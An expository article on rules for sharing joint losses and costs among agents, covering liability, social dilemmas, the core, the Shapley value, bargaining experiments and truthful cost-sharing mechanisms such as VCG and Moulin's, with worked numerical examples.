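# Rules for sharing losses among agents, and the cooperation they support

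## What is a consequence-sharing rule, and what does it change?

A consequence-sharing rule is announced in advance and sets how much of a joint cost or loss each agent bears. An agent is any party that chooses among actions and bears costs, such as a person, a firm, or a program acting for someone. Such rules go by several names. Flatmates who split a heating bill use what economists call cost sharing. A court that makes a driver pay for an accident assigns liability. A clearing house, the institution that stands between the two sides of derivatives trades, allocates losses among its members when one of them defaults. *Loss Sharing in Central Clearinghouses* (Kubitza, Pelizzon and Getmansky Sherman, 2023) shows in a model that the loss-sharing rule determines who gains and who loses from clearing. Firms also share losses by agreement. In 2007, Sanyo and Lenovo shared the cost of recalling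 laptop batteries, although the faulty design was Sanyo's (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Sethuraman, 2024, *Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment*).

Researchers in several fields study these rules. Cooperative game theory is partly about how a group can divide the costs or benefits of a joint effort. *Cost Sharing* (Jain and Mahdian, 2007) describes the aim as a division that takes account of individual and group incentives as well as fairness. Mechanism design is the design of rules that work when agents know things the designer does not. Contract theory deals with pay and penalties when effort is hidden, and the economics of liability deals with how a duty to pay damages changes the care people take.

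### Agents, actions, losses and shares

The fields use the same basic model. Each of *n* agents chooses an action, and some actions cost more than others. The actions, possibly along with chance, produce a joint loss *L*. The rule takes a record of what happened and assigns each agent *i* a share *s*ᵢ. An agent's total cost is the cost of its action plus its share. A rule is balanced if the shares always add up to the loss, *s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ = *L*.

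The contents of the record vary. For Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation*, who study networks of contracts in which one cancelled delivery forces the next cancellation, it consists of the chain of cancelled contracts and the loss attached to every contract in the network. In cost sharing, as Moulin and Vohra define it, it consists of the quantities that the agents demand and the function that turns demands into a cost. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, works with a much poorer record, the team's total output and nothing else. (Sharing an output and sharing a loss are the same problem with the sign reversed.)

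Without balance, the shares may exceed the loss, and someone has to take away or destroy the surplus, or they may fall short, and someone outside has to make up the difference. Gudmundsson and colleagues want to avoid both problems. They also rule out negative shares, so that no agent profits from a disruption that harms others.

The theory predicts behaviour by assuming that every agent knows the rule and picks the action with the lowest total cost to itself. An action is dominant if it is best for an agent whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent would gain by changing its choice alone. The cooperative outcome has the lowest total cost to all agents combined, but self-interested agents may not reach it.

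Self-interest is a strong assumption. Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, observes that people vote, give money to public television and don't rob banks even where they could get away with it, so considerations other than the outside payoff must guide some of their choices. The theory can account for conscience by subtracting something from the payoff of acting against it, but then the designer has to know how much to subtract. The calculations below leave conscience out.

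### Three agents, four rules

Three agents share a building. Each can take care, at a cost of 4, or do nothing. Each careless agent adds 9 to the loss, whatever the other two do. The 9 can be an average, since a risk-neutral agent treats a one-in-ten chance of losing 90 the same as a certain loss of 9. Because care costs 4 and prevents a loss of 9, the cooperative outcome is for all three to take care, at a total cost of 12. If none of them does, the loss is 27.

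| Rule | What carelessness adds to an agent's own payment | What the agents do | Joint loss | Each agent's total cost | Sum of payments for a loss *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 3 | All are careless | 27 | 9 | *L* |
| The causer pays | 9 | All take care | 0 | 4 | *L* |
| Each bears the whole loss | 9 | All take care | 0 | 4 | 3*L* |
| Nobody in the group pays | 0 | All are careless | 27 | 0 | 0 |

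Under an equal split, an agent that takes care spends 4 and lowers its own share of the loss by only 3, because two thirds of the benefit goes to the others. Its total loss, including any spending on care, is 4 if it takes care and 3 if it is careless when both others take care, 7 and 6 when one of them is careless, and 10 and 9 when both are. Carelessness is better by 1 in every case, so it is the dominant strategy, and all three agents lose 9 each when they could have lost 4 each by all taking care.

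This is a social dilemma as Dawes defines it. Each individual does better by defecting no matter what the others do, yet all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. His earlier paper, Dawes (1974), *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-making*, opens with a game with nearly the same structure. Each of three players puts a blue or a red poker chip into an envelope. A blue chip earns the player a dollar. A red chip earns three dollars but triggers a three-dollar fine, split equally among all three players. Choosing red always earns a player a dollar more than choosing blue, but if everyone chooses red, nobody earns anything.

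Dawes also works out how the temptation depends on the size of the group. With *N* agents and the numbers of the building example, a careless agent saves 4 but bears 9/*N* of the resulting loss, so its net gain is 4 − 9/*N*. That is 1 for three agents and 3.70, nearly the whole cost of care, for thirty. For two agents it is −0.50, because each would bear 4.50 of any loss it caused, which is more than care costs, so an equal split would work. An equal split therefore fails only when an agent's own share of the harm is less than the cost of preventing it.

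If the causer pays, an agent compares 4 with 9 and takes care, again whatever the others do. The rule is balanced, and for any given loss it collects the same total as the equal split but distributes the payments differently. However, applying it requires knowing who caused what. The example also favors this rule because the separate harms add up. If one careless agent were enough to burn the building down and two were careless, the fire would have happened even if one of them had taken care, so each could truthfully deny having made a difference.

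Charging each agent the whole loss gives the same incentive without anyone having to find out who caused it. A careless agent adds 9 to the total loss and so 9 to its own payment. In *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, Cooter and Porat (2007) propose a rule of this type for cases where the total harm can be verified but each actor's part in it cannot. Every participant is liable for the entire difference between the actual harm and the optimal harm. In the building the optimal harm is zero, so each agent is liable for the whole loss. The payments then add up to more than the loss, since a loss of 9 would bring in 27, and someone other than the three agents has to receive the additional 18. If all three take care, they pay only when an accident happens anyway.

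If nobody in the group bears the loss, taking care costs an agent 4 and saves it nothing. The agents are therefore careless, and outsiders bear the loss of 27. Each agent is better off than under any of the other rules, which is a reason not to judge a rule by the group's costs alone.

*The Inefficiency of Splitting the Bill*, by Gneezy, Haruvy and Yafe, describes a restaurant experiment that comes close to testing three of these rules. Groups of strangers ordered a meal, and the experimenters varied who would pay for it. Diners who paid for their own food ordered 37 shekels' worth on average, those who split the bill 51, and those whose meal the experimenters paid for 82. The theory predicts this ranking. Diners who split the bill six ways paid only a sixth of the price of each dish, which might seem enough to make them order more than they did. A small follow-up suggests that consideration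 for the others was not what held them back, because people who paid a sixth of their own bill, and so cost the other diners nothing, ordered about as much. Friends who eat together every week may behave differently from strangers sharing one meal. The diners did see the problem with splitting, since they preferred to pay individually.

### Before the loss and after it

Suppose agents 1 and 2 have been careless, agent 3 has taken care, and the loss is 18. An equal split charges them 6 each. If the causers pay, the charges are 9, 9 and 0. Either way the total cost is 22, the loss plus the 4 that agent 3 spent, and dividing the loss differently can no longer change that total. The remaining question is how to divide the loss fairly, and a large literature studies questions of this kind. Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, surveys work on dividing a joint cost equitably,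 and on the related problem of rationing a single commodity among people with different needs, demands or liabilities. *An Experimental Game of Loss Sharing* isolates the question in the laboratory. Groups of four participants with unequal endowments have to agree on what each will contribute to a financial loss that the experimenters imposed and the participants could not have prevented.

Choosing the causer-pays rule over the equal split before anyone acts lowers the total cost by 15, from 27 to 12, but only if agents anticipate how their actions will affect what they are charged. Ghavidel, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) point out in *Incentive Design in a Distributed Problem with Strategic Agents* that work on cost allocation has classically assumed agents who do not anticipate this, whereas mechanism design assumes they are strategic. In the building, agents who did not anticipate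 their share would consider only the 4 that care costs, so they would be careless under all four rules. If agents do not know the rule or cannot work it out in advance, it can still divide a loss fairly, but it will not prevent losses.

The division of losses that seems right after a failure may not be the best one to announce beforehand. *Sharing Sequentially Triggered Losses*, by Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Ko, studies chains in which one agent's failure forces the next to fail, and looks for a division that balances fairness against incentives for accident prevention. Its approach is mainly normative and starts from losses that have already occurred. In a later model by Gudmundsson and colleagues, agents decide how much to invest in reliability before anything fails, knowing how they will share any losses. The intuitive rule that the first to fail pays for everything can then drive agents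 to spend more on prevention than the losses would have cost. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* also treats incentives separately, covering the effect of liability on the incentive to reduce risk before the compensation of victims and the allocation of risk.

### Two meanings of stability

Calling a cooperative outcome stable can mean that no single agent gains by deviating, which makes it a Nash equilibrium, or that no group gains by leaving and looking after itself. The divisions of a joint cost that give no group a reason to leave form the core. A rule can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

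If agents who leave the building are liable for the losses they cause and can hold one another to taking care, leaving costs each of them 4, whatever the size of the group. Under the equal split, each agent also pays 4 when all three are careful, so no group has a reason to leave. But each agent could cut its cost from 4 to 3 by becoming careless, so the outcome is unstable even if nobody leaves.

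A fixed charge can produce the opposite failure. If the causer still pays, but agent 1 also pays a fixed charge of 6, split equally between the other two agents, care remains dominant for all three because the charge does not depend on what anyone does. But the agents' total costs are now 10, 1 and 1, and agent 1 would do far better on its own. Fixed transfers like this let a designer adjust how much each agent pays without changing the incentive to take care, until some agent would do better by leaving.

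Some authors also require protection against collusion by small groups. Gudmundsson and colleagues require that no agent's deviation make any pair of agents better off, since the partner who gained could otherwise compensate the deviator. Joint moves can also be desirable. When all three agents are careless under an equal split, two who switched to care together would each pay 7 instead of 9. Neither would keep to the agreement without some further means of enforcement, because returning to carelessness lowers an agent's cost from 7 to 6.

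### What the designer can observe

Which of the four rules is available depends on what the designer, the party that writes the rule, can find out.

A designer who observes actions can charge agents for failing to take care whether or not harm follows, and any charge above 4 is enough. Observing causes is different once luck plays a part, because a careless agent may cause no harm and leave nothing to trace. Making whoever causes a loss pay for it still works on average, and the designer never has to establish how careful anyone was. Both kinds of knowledge take resources to obtain. Dawes warns that changing the payoffs in a social dilemma uses up resources, sometimes more than cooperation is worth. In the building, if a reliable way of tracing causes costs more than 15 to maintain, the agents and their victims would be better off tolerating the carelessness.

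The agents' private costs may also be hidden. Suppose agent 3's cost of care is 12 instead of 4. The total cost is then 17 if only agent 3 is careless, and 20 if everyone takes care. A designer who orders agents to take care has to know this, but if agents who report a high cost can be careless without paying, every agent has a reason to claim a cost of 12. Making the causer pay avoids this problem, because each agent compares its own cost with 9 and nobody has to report anything. Other rules depend on reports, so they need a truthful mechanism, in which honest reporting is a dominant action.

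Often only the total loss can be observed. Cooter and Porat give the example of an environmental agency, which can often measure a region's pollution much more easily than each polluter's share of it. In the building, we can infer from a loss of 18 that two agents were careless, but not which two. The loss can still be split equally or charged in full to every agent, but it cannot be charged to whoever caused it. These are the conditions for moral hazard, the incentive to take too little care when care is costly and unobserved and mostly benefits others. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, derives the exact condition under which additional information, even if imperfect, improves on a contract that depends on the outcome alone. Border proves that when team members can adjust their effort continuously, no balanced rule based on the total alone makes the cooperative outcome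 a Nash equilibrium. The result is due to Holmstrom (1982), who concludes in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that an outsider has to administer incentives that do not balance. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, however, a balanced rule can usually achieve efficiency if the designer observes enough separate dimensions of what the team produces.

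## How can a joint cost be divided so that no group wants to leave?

Whether a group wants to leave depends on what its members would pay without the others. A cost game records this for every possible group. It consists of a set *N* of *n* agents and a function *C*, where *C*(*S*) is the lowest cost at which the members of a group *S* could meet their own needs. A division charges each agent *i* an amount *x*ᵢ. It lies in the core if it meets two conditions:

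- The payments cover the joint cost exactly: Σ *x*ᵢ over all agents in *N* equals *C*(*N*).
- No group pays more than it would alone: Σ *x*ᵢ over the members of *S* is at most *C*(*S*), for every group *S*.

### When no division is stable

Suppose three households need water. A small pump serves one or two of them and costs 4, and a large pump serves all three and costs 7. Sharing the large pump is the cheapest arrangement, because two small ones would cost 8. But any two households can buy a small pump for themselves, so the core requires

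*x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 4, *x*₁ + *x*₃ ≤ 4, *x*₂ + *x*₃ ≤ 4.

Each household appears in two of these constraints, so adding them up gives 2(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃) ≤ 12. The three can therefore pay at most 6 between them, but the pump costs 7, so the core is empty. If each household pays a third of the price, any two of them pay 4.67 and would save 0.67 by leaving. The household left behind would then have to pay 4 on its own, and it could lure one of the others away by offering to pay 2.50 towards a small pump. Side payments among the three cannot prevent such defections, since any division of the 7 leaves some pair paying more than 4. An outside subsidy of 1 would prevent them, with each household paying 2.

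Bondareva and Shapley, in papers of 1963 and 1967, found the exact condition for a non-empty core. Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026), in *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools*, give a version for costs. Attach a weight λ*ₛ* ≥ 0 to every group *S*, such that for each agent the weights of the groups containing it add up to 1. The core is non-empty if and only if all such weights satisfy

Σ λ*ₛ* *C*(*S*) ≥ *C*(*N*).

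We can read the weights as a timetable. Each agent divides its time among several groups, and a group that operates for a fraction λ*ₛ* of the time incurs that fraction of its cost. The core is non-empty exactly when no timetable is cheaper than having everyone together all the time. In the pump example, each household could spend half its time with each of the other two, at a cost of ½(4 + 4 + 4) = 6, which is less than 7. (Game theorists call such weights balanced, but the word has nothing to do with balanced rules.)

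If a core division exists, multiplying each group's constraint by its weight and adding the results gives *C*(*N*) ≤ Σ λ*ₛ* *C*(*S*), because every agent's payment counts exactly once on the left side. The converse uses the duality theorem of linear programming, by which the most that agents can pay without any group objecting equals the cost of the cheapest timetable. If no timetable costs less than *C*(*N*), the agents can cover the whole cost this way.

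### The Shapley value

A core can also contain many divisions, and then a designer needs some way of choosing among them. Lloyd Shapley proposed a formula in the early 1950s that always selects exactly one division. The agents join one at a time, each pays the cost it adds to the group already there, and the Shapley value is the average of these payments over all *n*! orders of joining:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *C*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *C*(*S*) ],

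where the sum runs over all groups *S* that do not contain *i*. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of *S* have joined before *i*.

It is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to the joint cost.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same cost to every group pay the same.
- Null player: an agent that never adds any cost pays nothing.
- Additivity: if a cost is the sum of two others, each agent's payment is the sum of its payments for those two.

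This is because every cost game is a sum of simple games, some with negative costs, in which a cost arises only when all members of some group *T* are present. In each simple game, agents outside *T* add nothing and so pay nothing, the members of *T* are interchangeable and so pay equally, and efficiency requires the payments to add up to the cost. Additivity then fixes the payments in every cost game. Of the four conditions, additivity is the least obviously required for fairness, but it has the practical advantage that agents pay the same whether they settle two bills together or separately.

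The airport problem, which Littlechild and Owen introduced in 1973, illustrates the formula. Three aircraft, A, B and C, need runways costing 6, 12 and 18. A longer runway also serves the smaller aircraft, so a group's cost is the cost of the longest runway any member needs.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 12 | 6 |
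| B, C, A | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Average | 2 | 5 | 11 |

A shortcut is to split the cost of each section of the runway equally among the aircraft that use it. All three aircraft use the first section, which costs 6, so each pays 2. B and C split the next 6, paying 3 each, and C alone pays the last 6. The shares are 2 for A, 2 + 3 = 5 for B and 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 for C.

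No group would pay less on its own. A and B together pay 7 instead of the 12 they would pay without C, and B and C pay 16 instead of 18. But this core also contains many other divisions, including 6 each and even 0 for A, 0 for B and 18 for C, so stability alone does little to determine what each aircraft should pay.

### When the Shapley value is stable

The Shapley value lies in the core whenever a newcomer adds no more cost to a larger group than to a smaller group within it. Suppose agents join in some order and each pays the cost it adds. Each member of a group *S* then pays no more than it would have added if only members of *S* had joined, in the same order. Those amounts would sum to *C*(*S*), so *S* pays at most *C*(*S*), and the division is in the core. The Shapley value is the average of these divisions over all orders, and it is also in the core because each constraint that holds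 for all of them holds for their average.

Runways meet this condition because a longer existing runway leaves less to build. The pumps do not meet it because a second household adds nothing to the cost of serving the first, but a third adds 3.

Without the condition, the Shapley value can be unstable even though a stable division exists. Suppose three firms each have goods to send, and a truck costs 6. Firm 3's small consignment fits into a truck with either of the other firms' goods, but firms 1 and 2 cannot share one. Firm 3 and either other firm therefore need one truck, which costs 6, while firms 1 and 2 need two, which cost 12. All three together also need two. Under the Shapley value, the firms pay 5, 5 and 2. Firms 1 and 3 then pay 7 between them, so they would do better to leave and hire one truck for 6. The only division in the core is 6, 6 and 0. Firm 3 gets the entire saving because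 the other two compete to carry its goods, though many people would call 5, 5 and 2 fairer.

The nucleolus is an alternative that prioritizes stability. A group's complaint is its payment minus its stand-alone cost, so it is negative when the group saves money. The nucleolus makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on, and it always lies in the core if there is one. For the trucks it gives 6, 6 and 0. For the runways it gives 3, 4.50 and 10.50, so every group smaller than the whole saves at least 3, whereas under the Shapley value B and C together save only 2. For the pumps no stable division exists, and both methods charge each household a third.

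The Shapley value has further uses, in truthful mechanisms and in proofs that equilibria exist, which the next two sections take up.

### Pooling risks and admitting newcomers

The costs so far have been certain. Agents that pool uncertain losses, such as insurers or countries exposed to hurricanes, also form a cost game if each agent has a risk measure ρ, which assigns a sum of money to an uncertain loss. *C*(*S*) is the lowest total of these sums that the members of *S* can reach by redistributing their losses among themselves. Blier-Wong and Lauzier assume that adding a sure loss of *c* raises the measure by *c*, so cash payments can move the gains from pooling between members without changing their total. They also assume that the measures are convex, a form of risk aversion in which the measure of a mixture of two losses is never more than the corresponding average of their separate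 measures. Under these assumptions the core is never empty, for the whole pool or for any group within it.

The proof works for risks but not for pumps because it requires each agent to take fractions of several losses, and a fraction of a pump is useless. Take any timetable of groups, each sharing its losses in the cheapest way. In the full pool, let every agent bear the weighted average of the losses it would have borne in its various groups. These averages add up to the pool's total loss, and by convexity they cost no more than the timetable. The full pool is therefore at least as cheap as any timetable, which is the Bondareva–Shapley condition.

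Suppose the risk measure is the mean of a loss plus its variance, and three agents have independent losses, each with mean 10 and variance 6. Alone, each agent has a cost of 16. If two agents split their combined loss equally, each has a cost of 13. If all three do, each has a cost of 12. No pair wants to leave the group of three, because the pair's total cost would rise from 24 to 26.

Now suppose a fourth agent applies to join, whose loss also has mean 10 but a variance of 46, giving it a cost of 56 alone. If all four split everything equally, each has a cost of 14, and the total falls from 92 to 56. But the three incumbents each had a cost of 12 before, so admitting the newcomer makes them worse off unless it compensates them. If it pays each of them 5, their costs fall to 9 each, its own is 29, still well below 56, and no group has a reason to leave.

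A core division protects the incumbents as a group but not each one individually. The trucks illustrate this. Suppose firms 1 and 3 share a truck and pay 4 and 2. When firm 2 arrives, the only stable division makes firm 1 pay 6, because firm 3 now has another partner to turn to. Blier-Wong and Lauzier therefore study a stronger requirement, which Sprumont introduced in 1990: a division for every possible group, each in that group's core, such that no incumbent ever pays more after an admission. Applying the Shapley value or the nucleolus afresh to each enlarged pool does not generally achieve it. (In the airport problem the Shapley value does, since a new aircraft can only increase the number that share each stretch of runway.)

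In this model, each of two rules works under certain conditions. The first divides the gains from pooling in proportion to the risk each member brings. It works if the pool's loss, suitably scaled, becomes less variable with every new member. The second charges members for their losses at the prices a market in risk would set. Each rule can work where the other fails, and founders can write either into a contract without knowing who will apply later. The model is meant for institutions that value risk in money and can pay one another cash, and it fits informal help among households less well.

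### What people agree on when they bargain over losses

The theory identifies divisions that groups would not reject, but people may have other reasons to accept or reject a division. *Against the proportionality principle* (Gaertner, Bradley and colleagues, 2019) reports the full-scale laboratory game of loss sharing, played by 90 groups of four students at five European universities. The members of each group received 5, 10, 15 and 20 euros or pounds, and together they had to give back 10. A randomly chosen member proposed a division, which took effect only if all four accepted. Otherwise another member made a proposal, and this continued for up to 20 minutes. If they still disagreed, the division was either drawn at random from the past proposals or chosen by the experimenter.

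No smaller group could settle anything on its own in this game, so the core excludes none of the permitted divisions. Only 79 of 675 proposals divided losses in proportion to endowments (1, 2, 3 and 4), and groups accepted eight of them. When someone else proposed this division, the two poorest members rejected it 77 and 70 per cent of the time, and the two richest 29 and 16 per cent. Of the 70 agreements that Gaertner and colleagues analyse, 69 per cent exempted the poorest member from any loss and 27 per cent exempted the two poorest.

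Self-interest explains part of this, but about half of the proposals by the two richest members also exempted the poorest. These richer members may have thought the exemption fair, or they may have wanted the poorest member's vote, and the unanimity rule makes it hard to tell these motives apart. In some London sessions, participants earned their endowments in a quiz, which might have weakened the case for sparing the poor. The quiz had no detectable effect on the final agreements, although only 24 groups played this version.

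*An Experimental Game of Loss Sharing* covers the first 30 groups in more detail. Of the 21 that reached agreement, three split the loss as exactly 0, 0, 2.50 and 7.50, leaving members with 5, 10, 12.50 and 12.50. This split makes their final holdings as equal as possible without anyone gaining from the loss. In ten groups somebody made a hostile proposal, typically one that put the whole loss on a single member. Eight of these ten failed to agree, compared with one of the other twenty. The proposals may have made agreement harder, but groups that were already deadlocked also had more time to make them.

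Majority voting produces very different divisions. Kim and Lim (2024), in *Multilateral Bargaining over the Division of Losses*, had 271 students in Hong Kong bargain in groups of three or five, under majority rule or unanimity. Each member started each period with 400 tokens, and the group had to divide a loss of 50 tokens per member. After a failed vote, the loss grew by 20 per cent and a new proposer was chosen at random. The students played 12 or 15 periods, in a new anonymous group each time, without talking to one another.

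Under majority rule, the core of this game is empty by a wide margin. Any majority can put the whole loss on the others, so its stand-alone cost is effectively zero, and some majority could pay less under any division. The groups still settled quickly, because a vote ended the bargaining. In the last five periods, approved proposals in groups of three put almost the entire loss on one member. In groups of five, 62 per cent of approved proposals put almost all of it on one member and 27 per cent on two. Proposers bore nothing in 60 of the 70 approved proposals.

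A self-interested proposer need not choose a division this extreme. If a group of three rejects a proposal, each member can expect to bear a third of a loss that has grown by 20 per cent, or 0.4 of the original loss. The proposer could therefore assign 0.4 to one member and 0.6 to the other, bear nothing and still win the vote. Kim and Lim show that this division and the one that puts everything on a single victim are both equilibria, as are those in between. A proposer dividing a gain keeps whatever it does not give its allies, so it has a reason to give them little. With a loss, the best a proposer can do is bear nothing, and it can still do so while reducing an ally's share, which makes the proposal more likely to pass.

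When decisions had to be unanimous, the same kind of students spread the loss over everyone, with proposers bearing somewhat less than the others. The voting rule, rather than a taste for unequal divisions, therefore seems to explain why groups singled out victims. Anonymity and constant reshuffling may have made this easier. A lasting group might be more careful, since anyone it singled out would still have a vote in later decisions.

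### Fixed actions and binding agreements

A cost game takes the agents' actions as given, but how the cost is divided can change those actions. Suppose aircraft B could be modified to need a runway costing only 6. C would still need the long one, so the total would remain 18, but the Shapley shares would change from 2, 5 and 11 to 2, 2 and 14. B would be willing to spend up to 3 on a modification that saves the group nothing. Risk pools face the same problem in the form of moral hazard. The core condition doesn't account for either effect, because it compares groups' costs with needs and risks held fixed.

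It also assumes that agents keep their agreements, but the equal split in the building gave them no reason to. Participation may need enforcement too. *Multilateral Bargaining over the Division of Losses* (Kim and Lim, 2019), an earlier draft of the bargaining study, points out that anyone who expects to bear part of a loss would rather not take part in dividing it. Participants in the laboratory could not quit. Outside the laboratory, the draft suggests, members could agree in advance to put the whole loss on anyone who stays away, but that threat works only if they can collect from people who have left.

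## Can a rule get truthful reports and still collect exactly the cost?

The divisions in the previous section assume that someone knows which agents should get the service. That depends on how much each agent values it, which often only the agent knows. A designer can ask, but agents will misreport their values if their answers affect what they pay.

Moulin and Shenker (1996), in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, use an example whose numbers would fit two households and a flood drain. Connecting one household costs 6 and connecting both costs 8. The drain would spare each household damage of 5, so the cooperative outcome is to connect both. If they split the cost in proportion to the values they report, each pays 4 when both report honestly. But if household 1 reports only 3 while household 2 reports honestly, the reports still cover the cost of 8, and household 1 pays only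 3. If both report 3, the reports add up to only 6 and neither household gets the drain, even though it was worth 10 to them together.

Ignoring the reports when setting payments doesn't make them truthful. If the households always split the cost equally, a household with a value of 5 gains by exaggerating its value whenever the other's low value would stop the project.

### Charging each agent for the harm it does to others

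Auctions have the same problem. As Schoppmann (2009), in *Collusion-Resistant Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*, explains, a winner who pays its own bid has a reason to bid less than the item is worth to it. Vickrey's remedy was to charge the winner the second-highest bid, which is what the runner-up loses through the winner's presence. Clarke and Groves extended the idea in the early 1970s, and the result is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism:

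1. Each agent *i* reports a value *v*ᵢ.
2. The mechanism serves the group with the greatest surplus, meaning total reported value minus cost. Call this surplus *W*.
3. For each agent *i*, it computes *W*₋ᵢ, the greatest surplus the others could reach without *i*.
4. Each agent that gets the service pays *W*₋ᵢ − (*W* − *v*ᵢ). The others pay nothing.

The term in brackets is the total value to the other agents when *i* is present, minus the whole cost. For the households, *W* is 10 − 8 = 2. Without household 1, household 2 would not connect, because its value of 5 is less than the cost of 6, so *W*₋₁ is 0. Household 1 therefore pays 0 − (2 − 5) = 3, and so does household 2.

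An agent's payoff, its true value minus its payment, equals its true value plus the others' reported values, minus the cost, minus *W*₋ᵢ. The agent cannot influence *W*₋ᵢ, and if it reports truthfully, the mechanism chooses the group that maximises the rest. Lying therefore cannot increase its payoff, whatever the others report, so honesty is dominant.

However, the payments total 6 and the drain costs 8. Dobzinski and Ovadia's *Combinatorial Cost Sharing* gives an example in which the VCG mechanism collects nothing. A service costs 1 however many agents use it, and every agent values it at more than 1. Each agent pays zero because the others would have bought the service anyway, so the agent's presence costs them nothing.

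Households can also enlarge the deficit by lying together. If household 1 reports 7 instead of 5, it still pays 3, but household 2's payment falls to 2. If both report 7, they pay 2 each, and the deficit rises from 2 to 4. In another of Moulin and Shenker's examples, serving one, two or three agents costs 3, 5 or 6, and the agents' values are 4, 1.20 and 1.20. If all three report honestly, only the first agent is served, and it pays the full 3. If the other two both claim a value of 4, all three are served and pay 1 each, leaving a deficit of 3.

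### Why no extra fee can balance the payments

A designer can try to make the payments add up to the cost by charging an extra fee. If household 1's fee depends only on household 2's report, it doesn't change household 1's incentives, and the designer can set it at any level, including below zero. Economists call VCG payments with such fees Groves mechanisms.

If a mechanism is efficient, meaning that it always produces the cooperative outcome, no other payments can make honesty a dominant strategy. Suppose household 2 reports 5. Connecting both households is then efficient whenever household 1's value is at least 3, so household 1 must pay exactly 3 more if it is connected than if it isn't. If it had to pay 3.50 more, a household with a value of 3.20 would pretend not to want the drain. If it had to pay only 2.50 more, a household with a value of 2.80 would report 3 and be connected even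 though that is inefficient.

We can still choose only the fee that a household pays either way. Household 1's fee is *f*₁(*b*) when household 2 reports *b*, and household 2's fee is *f*₂(*a*) when household 1 reports *a*. Balance then requires the following.

| Reports | Who connects | Cost | Charges for connecting | Condition on the fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Nobody | 0 | 0 | *f*₁(0) + *f*₂(0) = 0 |
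| 5 and 0 | Nobody | 0 | 0 | *f*₁(0) + *f*₂(5) = 0 |
| 0 and 5 | Nobody | 0 | 0 | *f*₁(5) + *f*₂(0) = 0 |
| 5 and 5 | Both | 8 | 6 | *f*₁(5) + *f*₂(5) = 2 |

The first and last rows together contain the same four fees as the two middle rows, but one pair of rows must add up to 2 and the other to 0. No fees can satisfy all four conditions, so truthfulness, efficiency and balance are incompatible even here.

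Green and Laffont (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved the first half of this argument in general, showing that only Groves mechanisms are both efficient and truthful if agents may have any valuations. Holmstrom (1979), in a separate paper from the one on observability, extends this result to narrower ranges of valuations. The impossibility result is often named after Green and Laffont, though Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2009), in *Quantifying Inefficiency in Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*, credit it to Green, Kohlberg and Laffont and to Roberts.

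A designer who insists on efficiency therefore needs an outsider to absorb deficits or surpluses. *Socially efficient mechanism on the minimum budget* (2024) looks for efficient mechanisms that keep the outsider's contribution as small as possible. *Coalition Incentive Compatibility* (Green and Laffont, 1979) shows that choosing the fees carefully doesn't stop groups from lying together either.

### Offering shares until everyone accepts

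The alternative is to insist on balance and give up some efficiency. Moulin's mechanism starts from a formula that divides the cost of serving any given group among its members, and works like an auction with rising prices:

1. Start with all the agents.
2. Offer each agent its share of the cost of serving the current group.
3. If everyone accepts, serve them at those shares.
4. If anyone refuses, drop one agent that did, recompute the shares and repeat.

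In practice the agents report their values at the start, and the mechanism accepts or refuses for them. The payments always balance, because the final shares add up to the cost of the final group.

Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy if no agent's share ever rises when the group grows. Sprumont proposed this property to protect the existing members of a risk pool. It ensures that offers never fall as agents drop out, so an agent gains nothing by refusing a share below its value, or by accepting one above its value in the hope of a lower offer later. If a newcomer never adds more cost to a larger group than to a smaller group within it, Shapley shares have this property, but the nucleolus may not.

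The same property protects the mechanism against agents who lie together, as long as no agent can pose as several. Suppose a joint lie brings in agents that honest reports would have excluded. Of these, take the one that the mechanism would have dropped first under honest reports. When it was dropped, its share exceeded its value, and the group still included everyone who gets the service under the lie. The group served under the lie is no larger, so the agent's share is at least as high and still exceeds its value. The mechanism would have dropped it again if it had reported honestly, so it must be one of the liars, and the lie has made it worse off. A lie that harms none of the liars therefore brings in nobody new. The group shrinks or stays the same, so nobody's share falls.

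This argument assumes that the liars cannot pay one another. Suppose a service costs 1, to be split equally between two agents who value it at 0.70 and 0.40. The second refuses to pay 0.50, the first then refuses to pay 1, and neither gets the service, though together they value it at 1.10. If the first secretly pays the second 0.15 to accept, each gains 0.05 and the collusion restores the efficient outcome.

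Shares that never rise when the group grows also lie in the core, because the same formula would charge a smaller group at least as much on its own. Where the core is empty, as for the three households and their pumps, no balanced formula has this property. When a newcomer adds no more cost to a larger group than to a smaller one, Moulin and Shenker report that a balanced mechanism gives every agent the same net benefit as some Moulin mechanism if it resists joint misreports, never pays agents, never makes honest agents lose by taking part, and lets every agent secure the service with a high enough bid.

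### How much efficiency balance can cost

Suppose again that a service costs 1 however many agents use it, and that three agents value it at 0.99, 0.49 and 0.33, just under 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Serving all three would yield a surplus of 1.81 − 1 = 0.81. Under equal shares, which are also the Shapley shares here, each agent would pay 0.333, so the third refuses. The other two would then pay 0.50 each, so the second refuses. The first would then have to pay 1, so it refuses too. Nobody is served, and the surplus of 0.81 is lost.

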